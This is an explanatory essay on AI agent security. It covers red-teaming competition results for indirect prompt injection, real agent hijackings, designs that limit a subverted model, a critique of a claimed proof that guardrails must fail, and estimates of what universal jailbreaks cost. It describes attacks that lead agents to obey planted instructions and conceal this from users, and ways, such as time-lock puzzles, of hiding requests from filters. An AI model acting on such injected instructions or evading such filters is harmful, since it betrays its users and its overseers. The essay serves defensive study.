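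Dziemian and colleagues ran a later competition with researchers from CAISI, the UK institute and several AI companies. It covered only indirect injection, and in nearly all scenarios an attack counted only if the agent's final answer also hid it from the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. They could adapt their attacks after seeing each agent's response. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). The success rate was 4.8% against agents that called tools such as email or shopping services, 3.1% against agents that operated a screen and 2.5% against coding agents.

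These rates can overstate or understate the risk. Participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers usually lack these advantages, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. But a rate per attempt also counts every failed experiment, so it can be low even when attackers eventually succeed in many scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, but participants still succeeded at least once in 13 of its 37 scenarios. Successes also kept accumulating at a roughly steady pace, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

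The 81% success rate for attacks on Claude is for the best attack that skilled testers could devise, while the 0.5% rate from about a year later is an average over everything people tried, so comparing them doesn't show how far the success rate fell. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of successful attacks on the models they had originally fooled, those on Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. The improvement seems to be mainly that working attacks have become harder to find.

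The clearest drop in attack success comes from running the same attacks on two generations of a model. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 previously successful attacks, which worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. But nobody had adapted these attacks to Gemini 3 Pro. CAISI's test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows how much adapting attacks to a model can matter, although that model also resisted older attacks much better than its predecessor did.

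CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that more capable models were not always more robust. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a difficult science test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often.

Newer models score high on robustness to prompt injection, but they are still weaker against indirect injection. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its GPT-6 Sol model was 99.99% robust to direct injection and 97.13% robust to indirect injection, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). These scores are not comparable with the competition's rates, which depend on how hard its participants tried. If the second score means that each hostile document independently has a 2.87% chance of succeeding, an agent that reads 100 of them has a 95% chance of obeying at least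 one.

Attacks have also worked outside competitions. Cross describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could leak a user's data without the user clicking on anything. Within ten days in July 2026, four research teams hijacked agents in different ways, and *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) traces all four attacks to the same flaw. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for attacking agents this way.

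### Designing for a subverted model

In the 2024 edition, Vassilev and colleagues wrote that no "comprehensive or foolproof solution" to indirect injection existed and called for more research. In the 2025 edition, they suggested that designers assume attacks will sometimes succeed and build the rest of the system to limit the damage. A model may leak sensitive data it can read or delete the wrong files if it can delete files, so the designer has to decide what each model can access.

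One method they mention is to use several models with different permissions. In the email example, a designer could split the assistant into two parts. The first is a model that reads messages but has no tools. For each message, it can only fill in a short form with the sender, the date and a choice between "urgent" and "not urgent". The second part can mark, move and send messages, but it receives only the user's request and the completed forms. The planted instruction reaches the first model, which might follow it but cannot mark anything as read or forward the inbox. If the software also clears the first model's context before each message, the marketing email can affect only its own form, and the deadline message still appears in the summary as urgent.

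Unlike most of the defenses above, this protection does not depend on the model recognizing an attack. Dziemian and colleagues also call for designs that keep untrusted text from steering an agent's actions. In his slides, Vassilev points to CaMeL, a 2025 defense that works out the steps of a task from the user's request alone, before the system reads any outside material.

This restriction limits what the assistant can do. A form with three fields is enough to sort mail, but not to answer a customer's questions or carry out a colleague's written request. For those tasks, the text of the message has to influence what the assistant does, so the designer must either let some untrusted text through or ask the user to approve each action.

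## The 2026 argument that no fixed set of guardrails can be complete

An assistant that acts on what strangers write needs some way to decide which text it may follow. *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, a preprint Vassilev released in December 2025, argued that no fixed set of rules can get this decision right every time. The peer-reviewed magazine IEEE Security & Privacy published the final version in May 2026. In NIST's June 9 announcement of the paper, Vassilev said the proof shows that no finite set of guardrails can be "universally robust against adversarial prompts." He had complained in 2024 that the available defenses lacked guarantees, and he was now saying that a complete guarantee is impossible.

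Help Net Security reported Vassilev's claim in 2026 under a headline that stated it as fact, *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*.

### Policies and checkers

Vassilev starts from a policy, the owner's decision about what the system may be used for. He calls prompts that break the policy "out-of-policy speech". By his definition, a system is aligned if it processes the acceptable prompts and blocks the others, and it is secure if attackers cannot force it out of alignment. Many researchers use "alignment" more broadly, for whether a system's behavior fits human intentions and values. Like "misuse enablement" in the 2025 taxonomy, Vassilev's definitions depend on the owner's rules, because he sees no universal standard of good and bad output.

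Vassilev counts almost every safeguard as a guardrail, from cleaning the training data to filtering outputs and monitoring the finished system. To reason about all of them at once, he represents them as a "checker", a program that receives a statement and a proposed proof and returns 1 only if the statement is true and the proof verifies it. In his example, the statement is that the policy deems a certain prompt unacceptable.

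### The proof

Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent, finite set of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Vassilev uses the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version, which concerns the length of computer programs. A short program can print a million zeros, but a string without a pattern has no program much shorter than itself. In Chaitin's version, the unproved statements have the form "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits".

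Such a statement is true for most long strings because there are fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than 2^1,000,001 programs have 1,000,000 bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one string. But there are 2^1,000,010 strings of exactly 1,000,010 bits, so more than 99.8% of them need a program longer than 1,000,000 bits.

Proving this for any particular string is a different matter. Suppose a checker could confirm such a proof for one of the prompts that a policy blocks. Then someone could write a program that works as follows:

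1. Go through the blocked prompts and all possible proofs, from the shortest to the longest.
2. For each pair, ask the checker whether the proof establishes that every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n bits.
3. When the checker accepts a proof, output the prompt and stop.

The search procedure and the checker take up a fixed number of bits, c, and writing down n takes about log₂ n more. If c is 10,000 and n is 1,000,000, the whole program has about 10,020 bits. If it ever stopped, it would output a prompt that, according to an accepted proof, no program of 1,000,000 bits or fewer can output. That is a contradiction, so the program never stops and the checker never accepts such a proof. A larger n widens the gap, since raising n to a billion lengthens the program by only about 10 bits.

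To apply this to a policy, Vassilev argues that every policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because adding harmless text to the longest blocked prompt gives a longer one that the policy also blocks. Since only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, Chaitin's statement must be true of infinitely many blocked prompts, and the checker cannot prove it for any of them. Vassilev concludes from this that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy and jailbreak the system.

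### From program length to harm

That conclusion does not follow from the checker's inability to prove that a prompt has no short program, because a guardrail only has to determine whether the prompt breaks the policy.

Consider a policy that bans every prompt containing the word "explosive". It blocks infinitely many prompts, and for infinitely many of them no checker can prove that they need a program of more than a million bits. So Vassilev's theorem holds for this policy. Yet an ordinary text search will find the word every time, and no banned prompt gets through. (It is a bad policy, because it blocks chemistry students and lets through anyone who uses a synonym, but the theorem is about enforcing policies and not about choosing them.)

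The argument in the preprint first goes wrong when Vassilev switches from one kind of statement to another. He introduces the checker with an example about whether a prompt is unacceptable, but the statement in the proof is about program length, and nothing connects the two. He also defines the set of prompts in the proof as those that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks". A prompt that got past the guardrails would not be in that set, so the proof does not cover such prompts.

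Redefining the set as all the prompts the owner would want to block would not repair this, because the search program goes through the members of the set one by one and needs a way to recognize them. A program that recognizes every such prompt would already be a perfect guardrail.

A chatbot that refuses every prompt is also a simple counterexample to Vassilev's remark in the announcement, because it has a single rule that no prompt can get past. Any claim that guardrails must fail can therefore hold only for systems that remain useful. Vassilev's definition of alignment includes this condition, since an aligned system processes acceptable prompts, but his proof does not use it.

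The news coverage does not seem to have prompted a rebuttal, though the gaps in the argument are visible in the preprint's definitions. The published version's abstract still claims "information-theoretic limitations" on security and alignment but no longer mentions Gödel.

### Finite context windows

In real systems, a prompt must fit in the model's context window. At Vassilev's average of four characters per token, a window of 1 million tokens holds about 4 million characters, or 32 million bits. The number of possible prompts is therefore finite, but it has more than 9 million digits. Vassilev points out that Earth does not have enough resources to test every possible prompt.

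Vassilev gives a separate theorem for this situation, with a two-case proof. In one case, each blocked prompt has a short program that outputs it, so Chaitin's statement is false for all of them. He counts this as satisfying the theorem because the checker does not accept the statement. But satisfying the theorem requires a true statement that the checker cannot confirm, and a checker that rejects a false statement is working properly.

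In the other case, at least one blocked prompt has no short program, and Vassilev repeats his earlier argument, letting n grow until it far exceeds the length of the search program. But n cannot grow that far in a finite window. A program can always output a prompt by containing a copy of it, so no prompt in the example needs a program much longer than 32 million bits. The search program must include the checker, and a safety classifier with 1 billion 16-bit parameters takes up 16 billion bits, about 500 times too many for the contradiction to arise, unless someone finds a way to compress it enormously.

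In principle, a table could list every prompt that fits in a model's context window and mark each one "allow" or "block". Nobody could build or store such a table, so defenders are limited in practice by their resources. Better methods can ease this limit, since a good classifier does not have to list prompts one at a time.

Vassilev also extends both theorems from blocked prompts to all truths an AI system might try to verify. For an ideal system with no limit on prompt length, the extension is close to Chaitin's theorem, and the objections about harm do not apply. Any fixed program that checks proofs will leave some truths unproved. Vassilev adds that AI may still prove things no human has proved, and that humans have similar limits. The version for finite windows has the same weaknesses as before.

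### Impossibility results that do concern harmful content

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions with arguments that do address forbidden content. Vassilev reviews several of their results and objects that they rely on strong assumptions, while he calls his own "the strongest and most general". But his theorem is general because it leaves out harm. The other results need their assumptions to specify what a filter must detect and what it can use to detect it.

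In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) consider a filter that examines a model's outputs. They call it exact if it blocks every forbidden output and lets through every permitted one. They prove that if the model can produce every possible string, an exact filter exists only if some algorithm can decide for every string whether the policy forbids it.

A list of banned phrases meets this condition, but a ban on harmful computer programs does not. For example, a chatbot could write a program that searches for a counterexample to an unproved mathematical conjecture and deletes the user's files if it finds one. To determine whether the program is harmful, a filter would have to settle the conjecture. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish, so no filter can sort all such programs correctly.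 Any filter that stops all the harmful ones must also block infinitely many harmless ones.

Amer and colleagues caution that this implies little in practice, because infinitely many mistakes can still be very rare. For any pattern of ordinary use, someone could in theory list enough outputs to cover 99.9% of it, let through the permitted ones and block everything else. That filter would never pass a forbidden output and would wrongly block a permitted one less than 0.1% of the time, although no general method exists for constructing such filters. The theorem also does not apply to models with a maximum output length. Amer and colleagues do not include Vassilev's paper in their review of related work, but they credit Glukhov and colleagues, who had applied similar reasoning to censorship in 2023. Glukhov's group also found that censorship can fail for short outputs if the recipient can decode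 text that the filter classifies as harmless.

Amer and colleagues find that exact enforcement is easier for actions than for text. Software that can check and block every action before an agent takes it can perfectly enforce a ban on deleting files, whatever the model has read. This supports limiting what a subverted model can do, the approach in NIST's 2025 edition. Such enforcement does not help when the action is allowed but the content is harmful, as when an agent with permission to send email sends a dangerous document.

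A different limit comes from cryptography. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study filters that examine prompts and run much faster than the model they protect. The filter must accept ordinary prompts with high probability, which again rules out refusing everything. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, messages that anyone can create quickly but that take a set amount of computation to open. Suppose a prompt hides a request in a puzzle that takes ten seconds to open, and the filter has one second while the model has a minute. The model can open the puzzle and act on the request, but the filter cannot detect that the prompt contains one.

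Ball and colleagues designed the model in this proof for the purpose, and they concede that its behavior is contrived. They also rely on unproved cryptographic assumptions. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, even much slower filters fail. For outputs, they construct models whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones, provided the filter has no direct access to the standard that determines harm. They conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. The main result on prompts might not apply to a filter as powerful as the model, but the owner could then use that filter as the model.

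These results show that some policies have no exact filter and some models have no reliable fast one, which is a narrower claim than Vassilev's. They do not show that every useful guardrail on every commercial chatbot has a prompt that defeats it. Vassilev's practical point in NIST's announcement, that human language gives attackers almost limitless ways to hide what they want, better supports that suspicion.

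### Raising the cost of an attack

Vassilev recommends that red teams constantly try to find new adversarial prompts before attackers do, that developers keep updating the guardrails against those prompts, and that operators prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. NIST contrasts this with a "one and done" approach to security. The advice does not depend on the proof. In the preprint, Vassilev notes that his proof gives attackers no method for finding an adversarial prompt, and that a prompt that worked against an old policy may fail against an updated one.

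The aim is to make new exploits cost more than attackers can spend. Vassilev compares them to zero-day exploits in ordinary software, which use flaws known only to the attacker. He said that finding and using one has often required the resources of a national government. Guardrails on AI systems are far easier to break, but on some systems they have become much stronger.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The institute's experts searched each model for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, meaning one that works across many harmful requests. They found one in the earlier model in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, but the later model took them more than 7 hours and required a new attack. They expect a novice would take far longer.

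Even so, the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and the answers they produced were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Biological misuse is among the best-defended areas, and jailbreaks for other harmful requests were often much easier to find. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute's red team, led by Vassilev's co-author Xander Davies, had obtained hacking tips from the newest ChatGPT in about six hours. That figure concerns hacking and the earlier ones concern biological misuse, so together they do not establish a trend.

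In July 2026, the research organization FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol that would cost less than about $14,000, while the cost for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro was less than $300 each.

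For the two stronger models, $14,000 is a minimum, since the testers did not find an attack at that price. That amount would deter a curious teenager but not a criminal group or a government. The difference between models matters at least as much, because an attacker who wants help with a weapon can choose whichever sufficiently capable model is cheapest to break. One company's spending on guardrails therefore protects the public only if its competitors spend too.

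The cost of each use of an attack also depends on how long the attack keeps working. A jailbreak that costs $14,000 to develop costs $1.40 per request if it works for 10,000 requests, but $1,400 per request if the operator blocks it after ten. Fast updates can therefore raise an attacker's costs even if the next jailbreak is no harder to find. But Vassilev warned that once hackers find a weakness in one company's system, someone usually exploits it soon afterward in another system that shares it.

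Amer and colleagues give a formula for the remaining risk. If a fraction α of all uses comes from attackers, and an attacker succeeds with probability σ and causes a loss of at least λ, then the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ. Suppose one use in 100,000 is an attack, 1% of attacks succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The average loss is 10 cents per use, or $1 million over 10 million uses. A filter that almost never errs on ordinary prompts does not reduce this loss unless it also makes attacks fail more often. Red-teaming and updates aim to lower σ, while plans for limiting damage and recovering quickly aim to lower λ.

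Continuous updating cannot protect models whose developers publish the weights. Users run these models on their own computers, where they can easily remove the trained refusals and switch off any filters, and the developer cannot patch a copy that someone has already downloaded. In late 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, citing outside data, reported that such open models were four to eight months behind the best proprietary ones. Even if a company keeps its guardrails ahead of attackers, an open model may therefore offer the dangerous capabilities they block in less than a year.
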